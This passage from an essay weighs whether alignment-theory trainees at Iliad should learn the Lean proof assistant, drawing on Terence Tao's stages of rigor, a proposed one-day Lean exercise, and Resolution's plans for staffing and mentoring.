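The choice of what to formalize also matters. *There is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal …*, a forum post by Rajarshi, a master's student in Bonn, proposed training 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians to write Lean proofs for Mathlib that would then serve as training data for mathematical AI. A commenter could not see why more contributors to Mathlib would make AI safer, and pointed out that companies such as Harmonic already work with Lean. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter,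 similarly warns that investment in Lean does not improve AI security by default. A course for alignment theorists should take its exercises from alignment theory, even if Mathlib's theorems are tidier.

### Tao's three stages

Another objection comes from Terence Tao's three stages of mathematical development, which *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) calls pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous. Students first learn calculus informally, through slopes and areas, and then rigorously, with ε and δ. Ideally, by the end of graduate school, they can reason by intuition again and make their informal arguments rigorous when necessary.

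A critic could say that Lean trains people for the middle stage and keeps them there. Tao's *On requests for career advice* warns that students too often discard their intuition once they learn rigor, and can then handle mathematics only formally. Luke, the Lean user who got lost in notation on the abundant-numbers task, had a similar problem. Most Iliad students also presumably learned to write rigorous proofs during their degrees, so they may have less to gain from Lean than first-year students do.

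But Tao also says that rigor should destroy bad intuition and clarify and strengthen good intuition. In his ideal state, every heuristic argument suggests a rigorous counterpart, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell's second-order approximation was what an experienced mathematician would try, but it had no rigorous counterpart in their setting. Lean would have been useful to them because they no longer wrote out every step.

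Lean seems most useful once a trainee has an informal argument and some examples and wants to know which intuitions hold up. Tao recommends asking what happens to a lemma without one of its hypotheses, and Lean makes that quick to try. It helps less with getting from a formal proof back to an idea. According to *A tale of two rigours*, universities mostly teach post-rigorous thinking by pairing students with mentors and hoping the students pick it up.

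Dougherty and a commenter disagreed over how much a formal proof is worth to someone who doesn't understand it. Dougherty imagines that an alien sends a gigabyte of Coq code proving the Riemann hypothesis, and argues that running it would not oblige anyone to believe the result. The commenter asked what could go wrong, apart from a false statement, which people should of course check. Dougherty was mainly concerned with understanding. A friend had suggested giving 1,000 experts 1,000 lines each, and Dougherty guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the computer.

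The commenter is right about truth, since little reason for doubt remains if the statement is correct and several independent kernels accept the proof. But Dougherty's point is stronger for a trainee, because 1,000 people who each understand one segment of the proof may include nobody who could use its idea in another proof.

### Where the hours would come from

The Intensive has about 130 hours of learning. Goodwin, the student in Indiana, spent two weeks on the Natural Number Game and the start of a textbook. That would take up half the Intensive, which is far too much time for Lean, especially since the studies in Hamburg and Michigan found that skill with a proof assistant often fails to carry over to proofs on paper. Trainees also need time to read widely, talk to researchers and learn which problems are worth working on.

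A day on Lean might be reasonable, since Iliad already gives a day to the practical side of machine learning, including how to rent computers and keep track of experiments. The Lean day could skip most tactics. In the morning, students could learn to read statements and find mistakes planted by a teacher. In the afternoon, the two students in each pair could separately formalize a definition from the previous day, then ask an AI system to prove their versions equivalent. Where it fails, they would have something specific to discuss. Students who like this could learn to write proofs during the Fellowship, which lasts about three times as long.

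Nobody has tested such a day. Iliad is well placed to do so because it teaches a similar course several times a year. One group could spend the day on Lean and the next could spend it on ordinary exercises. Iliad could then give both groups an informal theorem with a missing assumption and compare how many students in each find it. With 16 to 30 students per group, the comparison could detect only a large difference, and the groups would have to be similar at the start.

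### If AI soon does the mathematics

In a talk in August 2026, Tao asked his audience to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks. As Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports, he thinks mathematicians would then have to consider their goals and values, including why they do mathematics and what counts as success. He already considers AI pretty good at producing and verifying proofs.

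This is a strong argument against spending months learning to write Lean proofs by hand, since a trainee who starts now will probably never be faster at it than an AI system. It is a weaker argument against learning to read and write formal statements, because someone still has to decide what to ask the system to prove. Miranda suspects AI may never be able to take over that decision, since knowing what a person wants may depend on being a person. That is speculative, and AI systems are already useful for finding mistakes in statements. But even if they become better than people at formalizing a clear idea, a trainee with a vague idea will need to recognize which of several precise versions they meant.

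Doing some proofs by hand also has educational value, because a student who has never had to find a missing assumption may not think to look for one in a finished AI proof. Schools faced a similar question with calculators, and they still teach some arithmetic by hand.

### Resolution and the supply of mentors

Resolution, the organization Geoffrey Irving now leads, is pursuing both theory and automation. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million.

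In its launch post, Resolution argues that theory makes it possible to automate more research because it provides better filters for promising directions. "A proof is worth a thousand experiments," it claims, and even a rough proof is worth hundreds. Experiments provide a second filter. Resolution does not expect a formal proof to give complete confidence, since its theories will be simplified and an experiment could always add something.

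This supports teaching people to check proofs, but Resolution argues that judgment about which theorems to prove is scarcer. The hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. People now acquire this judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship, and Resolution finds that AI systems do not yet have as much of it as the best researchers.

Yet Resolution does not currently plan to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them, because it will compete with other organizations for the few experienced researchers. It would welcome ways to offset this, such as postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own ideas, and is talking to organizations that focus on training. Its choice is understandable if superintelligence may be only a few years away, but it leaves newcomers with fewer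 people to learn from. Lean could save the remaining mentors some time checking proofs, but it can't replace watching a good researcher abandon a definition.

Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute may take on some of this teaching. Be Giant reports that the institute's first full research semester will start in January 2027, with seminars and working groups to teach people existing theories. The institute also intends to skip academic peer review when necessary and publish quickly through lecture notes and blogs. Adding Lean files to these notes would be useful, since newcomers will study results that no referee has read.
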